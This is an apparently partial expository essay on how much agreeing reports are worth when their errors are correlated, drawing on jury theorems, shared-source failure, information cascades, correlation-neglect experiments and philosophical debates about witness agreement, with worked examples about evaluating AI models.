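Ten favourable reports therefore multiply the odds that the model is sound by about 17 with the shared failure and about 250 with the varying miss rate. A sceptic who starts at 5% would end at 47% in the first case and 93% in the second. Treating the ten reports as 3.1 independent ones would multiply the odds by 5 to the power 3.1, or roughly 140, which is about eight times too high for the first case and too low for the second. The false-pass rate and the correlation fix the probabilities for one or two tests, so the two cases differ only from the third test onwards.

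Suppose instead that every test always catches the same half of all faults, and that each test independently misses the other half with probability 0.4. The false-pass rate is again 0.2 and the correlation 0.25, but all ten tests pass a faulty model with probability 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰, so the likelihood ratio is about 19,000. With this false-pass rate and correlation, that is the highest ratio possible if the tests err independently given a common miss rate, and the shared failure gives the lowest.

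Lenders face the same problem when they estimate how many borrowers might default together. *Model Risk in Credit Risk* (2019) describes every possible joint distribution of defaults for interchangeable borrowers with a given default rate and correlation, and derives bounds on the lender's risk. Such bounds are wider because they do not assume a common miss rate. For our ten tests, they put the probability of ten false passes between 0 and 0.072.

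The average and the correlation are more informative about less extreme outcomes than about extreme ones such as ten false passes out of ten. According to *Machine learning techniques in joint default assessment* (2022), they are the most relevant quantities for the total number of defaults when the extreme percentile is excluded.

Someone with a large collection of models known to be faulty could tell the two main situations apart by counting how many models pass seven, eight or nine of the ten tests. About 5.5% do so with the varying miss rate, compared with about one in 8,000 with the shared failure, because either the defect is present and all ten tests pass the model, or it is absent and few do. Counts of unanimous errors are therefore worth publishing alongside a correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine AI judges with an effective number of 2.18 were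 all wrong on 51 items, though independence predicted fewer than one.

In the calculation above, sound models never fail a test. If a sound model instead passes each test independently with probability 0.9, it passes all ten only 35% of the time, and the likelihood ratios fall to about 6 and 87.

### How much a jury's reliability can vary

Majority votes raise the same difficulty even with three voters. Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, calculated the highest and lowest reliability that a jury could have for a given competence and correlation. Three independent jurors who are each right with probability 0.75 reach the right majority verdict with probability 0.844. If each pair has a correlation of 0.2, that probability can be anywhere from 0.70, which is worse than one juror alone, to 0.90, which is better than three independent jurors.

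The range comes from the different ways errors can be grouped. Any two jurors are both wrong with probability 0.25² + 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1. There are three pairs of jurors, so the average number of wrong pairs per case is 0.3. A case has three wrong pairs if all three jurors are wrong, and one if exactly two are wrong. If w is the probability that all three are wrong, then exactly two are wrong with probability 0.3 − 3w. The majority is wrong in both kinds of case, so it is wrong with probability w + (0.3 − 3w) = 0.3 − 2w and right with probability 0.7 + 2w.

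If competence and correlation stay fixed, a higher probability of unanimous error therefore makes the majority more reliable. The errors are concentrated in fewer cases, so the majority is right more often.

A single figure requires a further assumption about how the three votes are related. The table compares several such assumptions with the two extremes.

| Assumption about the three votes | Majority right | All three wrong |
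|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible reliability | 0.70 | 0 |
| No third-order correlation | 0.788 | 0.044 |
| Beta-distributed competence | 0.800 | 0.050 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.804 | 0.052 |
| As close as possible to independence | 0.844 | 0.072 |
| Highest possible reliability | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Third-order correlation measures dependence among three votes that the pairwise correlations do not capture. The maximum-entropy method chooses the most evenly spread distribution that fits the known figures. The method that stays close to independence minimises the squared differences from the probabilities for independent jurors. Kaniovski proved that this method gives the same reliability whatever the correlation when jurors are equally competent and equally correlated and decide by simple majority. The beta row uses a formula from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), a study of three language models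 that recommend shares.

A jury with a reliable majority can still provide weaker evidence when it is unanimous than independent jurors would. Suppose the probabilities of right and wrong votes are the same whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. In the jury with the most reliable majority, all three jurors are right with probability 0.45 and all wrong with probability 0.10, so a unanimous verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 4.5, compared with 27 for independent jurors. In the jury with the least reliable majority, the three are never all wrong, so a unanimous verdict is conclusive.

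The majority's accuracy can vary even when the correlation between every pair of jurors is zero. For three uncorrelated jurors with competence 0.75, Kaniovski's bounds are 0.813 and 0.938, although the effective number is always exactly 3. In a more extreme case, three jurors are each right half the time. Suppose that exactly two are right in three quarters of cases, with each pair equally likely, and none is right in the remaining quarter. Knowing whether one juror is right does not help predict whether a second is, but knowing whether each of two jurors is right determines whether the third is. Their majority is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for independent jurors of the same competence.

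The statistician Raghu Raj Bahadur showed in 1961 that adding correlations among three votes, four votes and so on can describe the joint distribution completely. This requires estimating many quantities. Ten tests have 1,013 correlations, one for each group of two or more tests, and Kaniovski notes that estimating the higher-order ones accurately takes extensive voting data.

Researchers often set higher-order correlations to zero. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2026), in *Dynamics of jury competence with correlated judgments*, stress that this is an assumption about the jury, not a neutral way to treat what is unknown. They also find that positive third-order correlation always makes a three-member jury less reliable.

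The assumption can decide whether a jury is worth consulting. With no third-order correlation, three jurors do worse than one whenever their pairwise correlation exceeds one third. If each juror is right with probability 0.75 and the correlation is 0.5, their majority is right with probability 0.703. Zhang's beta-distributed model gives 0.766 for the same values, which is slightly better than a single juror.

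### When negative correlation helps

If errors are negatively correlated, one evaluator tends to be right where another is wrong, and the effective number of reports exceeds the actual number. Two reports with a correlation of −0.5 count as four independent ones. Larger groups cannot have strongly negative correlations between all pairs, because the variance of an average cannot be negative. For k reports, r must be at least −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten reports. Kaniovski explains that if two jurors always disagree on a yes-or-no question, a third cannot disagree with both.

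Kaniovski proved that when there are no higher-order correlations, negative correlation between jurors' votes makes the majority more reliable if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. For example, three jurors who are each right with probability 0.75 and whose votes have a correlation of −0.1 reach the right verdict with probability 0.872, compared with 0.844 for independent jurors.

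A slightly negative correlation does not guarantee that a majority will do better than it would with independent jurors, unless we also assume something about higher-order correlations. Counting wrong pairs as before shows that, for three jurors with competence 0.75, the majority is certain to do better only when the correlation is below about −0.056.

The gain can be large when evaluators miss different faults. Suppose each of three evaluators misses a quarter of all faults, but no two ever miss the same one. Their errors have a correlation of −1/3, which gives an effective number of 9. At least two evaluators catch any given fault, so a majority vote is never wrong about a faulty model. An organisation could try to approach this by designing each new test around faults that the existing tests miss.

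Pairing voters can have a similar effect in a larger group. *A Condorcet jury theorem for couples* considers a jury of independent couples, in which the two members of each couple are equally competent but correlated. A majority vote of the whole jury is always at least as reliable as a vote by one member from each couple, and when the correlation is negative it can be much more reliable than if everyone voted independently. Suppose the members of five couples are each right with probability 0.7 and are never both wrong. Couples who disagree cancel out and the rest vote correctly, so the wrong side can never win a majority. The vote is tied only if all five couples disagree, which has probability 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If a coin toss settles ties, the group is right with probability 0.96, compared with 0.90 for ten independent voters and 0.84 for five.

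Unanimous error can be more likely than it would be among independent tests, even when every pair of tests is negatively correlated. Suppose that three tests each miss a quarter of all faults, that all three miss the same 5% of faults, and that their remaining misses never overlap. The correlation between each pair is about −0.07, and a majority of the tests catches 95% of faults, compared with 84% for independent tests. But all three tests miss 5% of faults, while three independent tests would all miss only 1.6%.

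## When agreeing witnesses rely on one source

In the earlier example of ten tests, a shared defect was present with probability 1/17, and ten favourable reports had a likelihood ratio of about 17. These figures are connected because, if a shared failure has probability c and sound models always pass, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1/c, however many favourable reports there are.

### The shared-failure formula

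Suppose several evaluators use the same dataset. With probability c, the dataset has a defect that makes all their reports favourable. If it has no defect, each evaluator independently passes a faulty model with probability b. Sound models always pass.

A faulty model can then get n favourable reports in two ways. Either the dataset is defective, which has probability c, or it is not and all n evaluators make mistakes of their own, which has probability (1 − c)bⁿ. A sound model gets n favourable reports with probability 1, so their likelihood ratio is

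1 / (c + (1 − c)bⁿ).

Adding reports shrinks bⁿ towards zero but leaves c unchanged, so the ratio rises towards a limit of 1/c. The table uses c = 0.1 and b = 0.3. A single evaluator therefore passes a faulty model with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37, and the column for independent reports assumes the same rate.

| Favourable reports | Likelihood ratio | Ratio if independent | Probability that the dataset is defective, if the model is faulty |
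|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 27% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 7.3 | 55% |
| 3 | 8.0 | 20 | 80% |
| 4 | 9.3 | 53 | 93% |
| 10 | just under 10 | 21,000 | over 99.9% |

The last column shows why the ratio levels off. If a faulty model has received two favourable reports, the dataset is probably defective, in which case a third evaluator who uses it is bound to report favourably too. The second report doubles the odds that the model is sound, but the fourth raises them by only 16%. A sceptic who starts with a 5% probability that the model is sound should raise it to 33% after four reports, and to no more than 34% however many more arrive. Treating the four reports as independent would raise it to 74%.

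Even a rare shared failure can weaken the evidence from agreement. With b = 0.3, four reports have a likelihood ratio of 123 if c is zero, but only 55 if c is 0.01. The shared failure starts to dominate when c is about as large as bⁿ, which is 0.0081 here. Better evaluators, or more of them, make bⁿ smaller, so rarer shared failures matter.

The formula also shows where further effort would help most. After four reports, a fifth from the same dataset raises the ratio from 9.3 to 9.8. A fifth from an equally good but separate dataset multiplies it by 2.7, to 25. If inspecting the original dataset lowered the probability of a defect from 0.1 to 0.02, the existing four reports would have a ratio of 36.

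Two of the assumptions are stricter than they need to be. If a sound model passes each test with probability 0.9 when the dataset is good, four favourable reports have a ratio of 6.4, and the ceiling of 10 still holds. The ratio can exceed 10 if a defect only makes false passes very likely. If a defect produces each false pass with probability 0.95, ten favourable reports have a ratio of about 17, because even a defective dataset would produce at least one unfavourable report about 40% of the time.

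This ceiling limits how much unanimous reports should change a reader's beliefs. It is different from the ceiling on a large jury's reliability, which limits how often a majority is right.

### Counting shared information once

Evaluators who share some information usually also have some of their own. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies how a decision-maker should combine the opinions of experts who are dependent because they share information. It works through examples with normally distributed data and with yes-or-no data, and reports surprising effects on the decision-maker's final opinion.

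Such calculations count each expert's private information, and count the shared part only once. Suppose two evaluators have both seen test results with a likelihood ratio of 6 in favour of a sound model. Each has also run private tests with a ratio of 2, and all three sets of results are conditionally independent. Each evaluator therefore reports a ratio of 12. Multiplying the two reports gives 144, which counts the shared results twice. The correct figure is 6 × 2 × 2 = 24.

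Private evidence can also point the other way. Suppose the shared results have a ratio of 6 in favour of a sound model, and each evaluator's private tests have a ratio of 1/2. Each evaluator would then report a ratio of 3. Two evaluators' combined evidence has a ratio of 6 × ½ × ½ = 1.5, which is weaker than either report alone. With a third evaluator in the same position, the ratio falls to 0.75. All three lean towards "sound" because of the results they share, but a reader who combined those results with all three sets of private tests would have a slight reason to think the model faulty.

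Estimates of a rate can behave in the same way. Suppose two evaluators each watch a model in 100 runs, 60 of them shared, and each sees it misbehave 10 times. If only two of those cases occurred in the shared runs, each evaluator saw eight more in the 40 runs that only it watched. The full record is then 18 cases in 140 runs, or 12.9%, although both evaluators reported 10%. If eight occurred in the shared runs, the full record is 12 cases in 140 runs, or 8.6%.

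A reader who cannot tell which observations overlap has a harder problem. Zeckhauser (1968), in a paper also called *Combining Overlapping Information*, proposed one way to formulate it. In the example, a reader who knows only that 60 runs overlap can average the two estimates, whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. By the formula for the effective number of votes, this average is as precise as 125 independent runs. Removing the duplicates would leave 140 runs, though a reader who overlooked the overlap would count 200. Evaluators could spare readers this difficulty by reporting results for shared and unshared runs separately.

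### Does a follower add evidence?

An evaluator may have no private information and simply endorse another's report. Many philosophers think such an endorsement is worthless. As Barnett (2019) notes in *Belief Dependence*, Adam Elga calls it "completely uncontroversial" that an additional opinion should count only to the extent that it is independent of those already considered.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave this view a mathematical form. He asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree, and whether it helps to count how many other experts take each side. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are as reliable as the guru, since they hold the same opinions, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to accept them. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better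 than hearing it once.

Goldman splits the likelihood ratio of two agreeing opinions into two factors. The first is the likelihood ratio of the source's opinion alone. For reports that a model is sound, the second is

P(follower agrees, given that the source is right) / P(follower agrees, given that the source is wrong).

A blind follower always agrees with the source, so this factor is 1/1 and the endorsement adds nothing. A follower who repeats only 80% of the source's favourable reports also adds nothing if they are equally likely to repeat correct and incorrect ones, because the factor is then 0.8/0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

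The follower's agreement is evidence only if the factor exceeds 1, which means the follower must be less likely to agree when the source is wrong than when it is right. Goldman says this can happen if the follower investigates separately, or studies the source's reasons and looks for objections the source missed. Goldman therefore already accepts that a critical follower can add evidence.

Goldman is less willing than the philosopher John Pollock to assume by default that experts are independent when nothing is known about how they formed their opinions. He replied that people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they do not influence each other. A whole field can also share a bias, which a layperson will find hard to detect.

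In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general, that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption, and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing. He gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold. He also finds some truth in Goldman's principle, and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it.

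In a cascade, people have evidence of their own, but their later verdicts add none. Suppose evaluators publish verdicts one after another on whether a model is sound. Each starts at even odds, reads all the earlier verdicts, and runs a private test that gives the right answer with probability 0.7. Each then publishes whichever verdict seems more probable, and tosses a coin if the two are equally probable. If the first two verdicts are favourable, they outweigh a single unfavourable test, so the third evaluator and everyone after will publish a favourable verdict whatever their own tests find. The first two verdicts multiply the odds that the model is sound by about 3, and so do a hundred favourable verdicts in a row. If the evaluators had published their test results instead, each favourable result would have multiplied the odds by 7/3.

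Jennifer Lackey's 2013 objection concerns followers who think about what they are copying. Barnett illustrates it with an exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer to a logic problem. Lackey calls Chad's dependence autonomous if he assesses how reliable Beth is and watches for signs that she is wrong, and non-autonomous if he merely parrots her.

Suppose that the question has two possible answers and that Beth is right five times in six. Her answer has a likelihood ratio of 5, and if Chad copies it blindly, the ratio for their agreement is still 5. Now suppose that he checks her answer, never changes a correct one, and catches half of her mistakes. He is then twice as likely to agree if she is right as if she is wrong, which doubles the ratio to 10. If he had solved the problem independently and as reliably as Beth, the ratio would be 25.

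Chad can add evidence even if he never looks at the problem. Suppose an outsider thinks Beth is equally likely to be a good student, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. Her answer alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If Chad can tell which she is and copies only from good students, learning that he copied her raises the ratio to 9. Barnett points out that the added evidence comes from Chad's favourable assessment of Beth. If the outsider already knew of that assessment, his copying would add nothing.

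These examples fit Goldman's condition and are compatible with his mathematics, because in each of them Chad is less likely to agree with Beth when she is wrong. Lackey is right that causal dependence on a source does not make someone's agreement worthless, and that real followers are often selective. The remaining dispute in a given case is how often the follower would have caught a mistake. If a follower never rejects a correct report, their agreement contributes a factor of 1.1 if they catch 10% of mistakes and a factor of 10 if they catch 90%.

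Lackey goes further and rejects the general principle that wholly dependent opinions add nothing, at least among people who are equally well informed and equally rational. She agrees that parroted opinions add nothing, but says this is because a parrot is irrational and so is not the source's equal. Barnett replies with a case in which nobody parrots anyone else. Millions of people, who may be perfectly rational and may never have met, judge the sex of chickens by one method, which is right 90% of the time and which nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a chicken is male, the probability that it is male is 0.9, the same as if only one of them had said so.

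Barnett proposes that one opinion depends completely on another if an outsider who knew the second could predict the first with certainty. Two laboratories that run the same program on the same transcripts meet this condition, even if neither knows of the other.

A reliable opinion can also add nothing to what someone already knows. In another of Barnett's examples, Dawn adopts whichever answer most of her three friends have given. If each friend is independently right with probability 0.7, Dawn is right with probability 0.784, so she is the best single person to ask. But her answer is worthless to someone who already knows her friends' answers. Similarly, a report that only summarises three evaluations adds nothing for a reader who has seen them, though it is useful to other readers.

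Dependence can also be partial. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, a Portuguese-language overview of the dispute, Alves and Posselt describe two experts who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Lackey argues that their two opinions should count for more than one, because each expert also used their own expertise to judge the book. The shared-failure formula gives the same result. With c = 0.1 and b = 0.3, a second evaluator who uses the same dataset raises the ratio from 2.7 to 5.5.

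Checking another evaluator's work has a similar limit. Suppose a reviewer reads the first evaluator's report, catches half of that evaluator's own mistakes, and cannot detect a defective dataset. A faulty model gets both a favourable report and the reviewer's endorsement with probability 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.235, so the two together have a ratio of 4.3. More reviewers of this kind would raise the ratio further, but never above 10. The outside reviewers who assessed Anthropic's reasoning from its internal report were in much the same position.

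### Do people discount shared sources?

Experiments suggest that many people count repeated information as if it were new. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants, mostly students in Bonn, to guess how many items an imaginary container held, and paid them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw A's estimate and three averages: A with B, A with C, and A with D.

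In one task the container held 10 items, and the first group saw the four computers' estimates, which were 12, 9, 10 and 0. The second group saw computer A's estimate of 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original estimates from these numbers, so both groups had the same information and the same best guess, 7.75. Simply averaging the second group's four numbers gives 9.88, because A's estimate then has a weight of 62.5% instead of 25%. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

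The groups' guesses differed significantly, in the expected direction, in nine of the ten tasks. Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect of the overlap on a scale from 0 (fully correcting for it) to 1 (averaging the numbers as they stand). The median participant scored 0.68 with overlapping information and 0.05 without it. Most people given overlapping information scored near 0 or near 1, and those with better school grades and reasoning scores tended to show less neglect.

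Most participants could evidently do the arithmetic needed to correct for shared information, but many did not notice that they needed to. Carelessness does not seem to be the main explanation. Participants had to answer questions about how the numbers arose before they could begin, and tripling the payments made them spend longer on the tasks but did not reduce the bias. The bias disappeared in a version with only two computers and one average, though that average was itself the best guess and participants could copy it. When Enke and Zimmermann added further combinations of the same two estimates, neglect rose by 0.34, although the arithmetic was no harder. It fell by 0.25 when participants switched between overlapping and separate information from task to task, which drew their attention to the difference.

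*The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) used invented news articles and essays. In the first experiment, 240 people rated how strongly they agreed that Japan's economy would continue to improve, on a scale from 0 to 100. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same number of articles, but all the optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third read one article on each side. Four more experiments, each with 240 new participants, varied the materials or procedure. The table shows the increase in average ratings compared with the group that read one article on each side.

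| Experiment | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles about Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 | +11 |
| Participants recalled the sources before rating | +14 | +11 |
| Participants who had just said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

In the first four experiments, the ratings for separate and repeated sources did not differ significantly. Participants could generally identify which sources the articles had cited, so poor memory does not explain the result. The fourth experiment is weaker evidence than the others because it compared groups of only about 40 people each and could easily have missed a six-point gap. In the third, after Yousif and colleagues excluded the highest and lowest fifths of the ratings, the group with one source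 gave significantly lower ratings than the group with four. This suggests that some people did discount the repetition.

People did discount agreement that came from one source when the question was whether students had seen a bear. One possible reason is that anyone can see a bear, so the number of people who saw it obviously matters. With an economic forecast, a reader may think that four journalists would not all cite an expert they considered unreliable. This is Lackey's point about vetting, and it would justify some extra confidence. Vetting was less likely in the student essays, since students lack the expertise to verify an economic claim, but Yousif and colleagues accept that students might still have chosen the most persuasive source. Enke and Zimmermann's experiment avoids this difficulty because a computer that takes an average does not vet anything.

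Open Forum's *Breaking the "illusion of consensus"* describes follow-up work by Saoirse Connor Desai, a psychologist at the University of New South Wales, who looked for ways to stop people being misled by a single repeated source. In the resulting 2022 study, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes found that separate sources persuaded people more than a repeated one did, but only when the experimenters strongly emphasised that the sources were independent. This emphasis might increase trust in separate sources without making people more suspicious of repetition.

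The average response also hides differences between people. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?* (2025), 78 American adults saw mock social-media posts about 60 real claims. Almost all moved towards the consensus view. On average, they were slightly more confident when the posts cited different experts than when the posts cited the same one, but only 23% consistently gave more weight to the different experts.

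People sometimes give correlated information too little weight. Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found that participants overvalued moderately or strongly correlated signals and undervalued weakly correlated ones. They show that this can happen if people neglect correlation and also overestimate each signal's precision. Someone who is too confident in the first report will undervalue a second, even when the second is nearly independent.

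## When the witnesses' reliability is unknown

Each witness or evaluator in the examples so far has a known error rate. Often, though, readers know little about a source except what it reports, so they have to judge the report and the source together. Agreement among several sources can make both the claim and the sources more credible, but it can also be a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Can worthless reports add up?

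The philosopher C. I. Lewis described the standard case in 1946. Several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same improbable story. One witness alone would do little to confirm it, but their agreement makes it highly probable. *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes his reasoning. A false witness could have told any of a very large number of stories, so several false witnesses would hardly ever tell the same one, just as several people drawing from a huge bag of marbles would hardly ever all draw the only white one.

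Lewis thought that each report needed at least a little credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. He argued that if the witnesses are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation, even if no single report has any credibility. BonJour was then a coherentist, someone who holds that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together and need no foundation of beliefs justified in some other way. He meant the witness example to show how support could arise from agreement alone.

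Michael Huemer published a proof against this claim in 1997. Let A be a statement, and let E₁ and E₂ be two reports that A is true. The first report multiplies the odds on A by its likelihood ratio, P(E₁ | A) / P(E₁ | not A). If the report leaves the probability of A unchanged, this ratio must be 1, so the witness is equally likely to assert A whether or not A is true. The same holds for the second report. If the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply to 1, so any number of such reports would leave the odds unchanged. By contrast, fifty independent reports with a ratio of 1.1 each multiply the odds by about 117, so Lewis was right that very weak reports can add up.

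*What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) extends the proof to reports that support each other without saying the same thing. In its example, Helen says a robbery suspect has a gun, and Peter says the suspect is a professional criminal. If neither report alone affects the probability of what it states, and each depends directly only on the fact it describes, then the two together do not affect the probability that both statements are true.

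The result can seem wrong because we easily imagine witnesses who are more credible than the proof allows. In *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Several witnesses independently name Smith, and we have as much reason to think them liars as truth-tellers. Suppose a liar names one of the nine innocent suspects at random. Each witness then names Smith with probability 1/2 if he is guilty and 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18 if he is innocent. One report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second raises it to 90%. A report would be worthless only if the witness were nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

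Roche accepts the proof but denies that it refutes coherentism. He thinks a fair test would assume ignorance about a source's reliability, not that the source is probably a liar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that having no credibility usually means that a report leaves the probability unchanged, not that the source's reliability is unknown.

### Changing the conditions

Huemer later concluded that coherentists could reject the assumption of conditional independence. The assumption excludes some witnesses who do not copy each other, as well as those who do. Suppose the witnesses to Smith's crime are either all truth-tellers, with probability 0.1, or all liars, with probability 0.9, and that liars still choose their false names separately. One report is no evidence of Smith's guilt, because each witness names him with probability 0.1 whether he is guilty or innocent. But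 two witnesses both name him with probability 0.1 if he is guilty and 0.9 × (1/9)² ≈ 0.011 if he is innocent, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9. Liars would rarely agree, so agreement suggests that these witnesses are truth-tellers.

In *Weak bayesian coherentism*, Huemer (2007) derived a general condition under which two sources without individual credibility can together support a claim. The condition is that, once the first witness has asserted the claim, the second must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false (*Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, the title of both Huemer's 2011 paper and an online summary of it). In the example, the second witness is certain to agree if Smith is guilty and has a 1/9 chance of agreeing if he is innocent.

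Oddly, this solution implies that if each report alone is worthless but two together support the claim, then the claim is also supported when neither witness asserts it. The probability that neither witness names Smith is 0.9 if he is guilty and about 0.81 if he is innocent, so learning that neither named him raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 11%. Huemer assumed that coherentists would not want this result.

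Huemer therefore proposed another definition of a report without credibility, under which the probability of the claim must stay the same when one witness asserts it and the other does not. Suppose that two witnesses both assert a claim with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false, and that each is the only one to assert it with probability 0.2 in either case. The likelihood ratio is then 4 if both assert the claim, 1 if only one does, and 0.4 if neither does. But someone who has heard only the first witness should double the odds of the claim, because that witness asserts it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false. Poston (2021) points out in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* that Huemer's 2011 conditions give up both of the original assumptions. The conditions are consistent, but they no longer describe witnesses whose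 reports are worthless when heard alone.

Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, showed that the impossibility results do not apply when testimonies agree on incidental details. To see how such details can help, suppose that each of two witnesses is equally likely to be a truth-teller or a liar, and that a liar always gives the wrong answer about whether Smith is guilty. If both say that he is guilty, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose that both also mention the colour of the getaway car, which could be any of 100 equally likely colours, and that liars pick a colour at random. Two truth-tellers always name the same colour, while two liars do so 1% of the time. Agreement on both guilt and colour therefore has a likelihood ratio of 100, although one witness's complete story still has a ratio of 1.

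The details help because the reports depend on the colour of the car as well as on Smith's guilt. The reports are independent given both facts, but not given his guilt alone. Similarly, two evaluators who independently describe the same unusual behaviour in a model provide evidence that two verdicts alone would not.

Poston defends coherentism by replacing probabilities with a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which scores a set of accepted and rejected statements. The score goes up when someone accepts a hypothesis together with the evidence it explains, or accepts one of two conflicting hypotheses and rejects the other. With one report from a witness of unknown reliability, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie with two points each. With several independent reports, the hypothesis that the witnesses are truthful scores higher, as BonJour expected. However, the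 score is not a probability, so a reader cannot use it to work out how far to change the odds.

### Witnesses who are reliable or guessing

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat a source's reliability as something to be learned from its reports. In their model, a source is reliable with probability r, and then it always reports the truth. Otherwise it is a randomiser, which gives a positive report with probability a, whatever the truth is. One positive report has the likelihood ratio

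(r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a).

Suppose investigators run laboratory tests to find out which of the ten suspects committed the crime. A reliable test always identifies the culprit, and an unreliable one picks a suspect at random on each run, so a = 0.1. Each test is reliable with probability 0.2. A report naming Smith has a ratio of 0.28/0.08 = 3.5. The table shows what happens as more results name Smith, either from separate tests whose reliability is independent or from one test run repeatedly.

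| Results, all naming Smith | Smith guilty (separate tests) | A given test reliable (separate tests) | Smith guilty (one test repeated) | The test reliable (one test repeated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 28% | 20% |
| 2 | 58% | 41% | 74% | 71% |
| 3 | 83% | 59% | 97% | 96% |
| 4 | 94% | 67% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The first result is evidence about Smith but not about the test, because reliable and unreliable tests were equally likely to name him. The second result is evidence about both. If two separate tests name the same suspect, he is more likely to be guilty, so each test is more likely to be reliable. With separate tests, the probability that a given one is reliable never rises above 71%, because an unreliable test might have named the real culprit by luck.

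### When repeating one test is better

In the table, repeating one test is more convincing than using separate tests. This conflicts with the variety-of-evidence thesis, the view that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than repeated evidence of the same kind. A test that picks suspects at random would rarely pick Smith three times in a row, so a consistent series is strong evidence that the test is reliable. Separate tests could each be unreliable for their own reasons.

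Two positive results from separate tests have the ratio given above, squared. Two from the same test have the ratio

(r + (1 − r)a²) / ((1 − r)a²).

Comparing these expressions shows that separate tests provide more support if and only if

(1 − r)(1 − a) < ½.

In the example, the left-hand side is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so repeating one test is better, giving a ratio of 26 against 12.25 for separate tests. Separate tests are always better if a test is more likely than not to be reliable, or if an unreliable one gives a positive report more than half the time. The second condition is plausible for many AI evaluations, since a poor test of behaviour may well pass most models.

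Whether separate tests give stronger support than a single test also depends on the number of positive reports. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) proved convergence results for large numbers of such reports. If r is 0.2 and a is 0.5, two positive reports have a ratio of 2.25 when they come from separate tests and 2 when they come from one test. Separate tests keep a small advantage for three and four reports, but five positive reports from one test have a ratio of 9, compared with 7.6 from five separate tests.

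Bovens and Hartmann also model calibration, which means trying an instrument on cases with known answers. An archaeologist might check a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. If one of the tests in the crime example correctly identifies the culprits in two solved cases, each with ten suspects, the probability that it is reliable rises from 20% to 96%. A single result naming Smith then has a ratio of 251, the same as three results naming him from an uncalibrated test. Calibration can also expose a test that names Smith in every case, whereas repeating the test on his case cannot.

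### Instruments with a constant bias

The advantage of repeating one test depends on how unreliable tests behave. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau (2013) criticises Bovens and Hartmann for treating unreliable sources as randomisers and for comparing only full independence with full dependence. Claveau finds that the variety-of-evidence thesis is correct again if unreliable sources are systematically biased.

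Suppose an unreliable test in the crime example picks a suspect at random when someone builds it and then names that suspect every time. The first result still has a ratio of 3.5. Running the same test again adds nothing, because a test of either kind always repeats its first result. A separate test that also names Smith raises the ratio to 12.25.

Partial independence makes the comparison harder. Suppose one laboratory built both tests, so either both are reliable or both are biased. If they are biased, each names its own randomly chosen suspect. When both name Smith, the ratio is 26, the same as for two runs of a randomising test and higher than for two fully independent tests. Two biased tests would probably have named different people, so agreement is evidence that the laboratory's tests are reliable. A shared builder can therefore make agreement more informative, unlike a shared bias,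 which makes it uninformative. Extensions of Claveau's model also contain cases where the variety-of-evidence thesis fails even though the sources are very probably reliable.

Real instruments rarely behave as simply as those in the two earlier models. Osimani and Landes, in *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023), object to the assumption in both models that unreliable instruments provide no information at all. In their own model, reliable instruments make random errors, and biased instruments lean towards one answer without always giving it.

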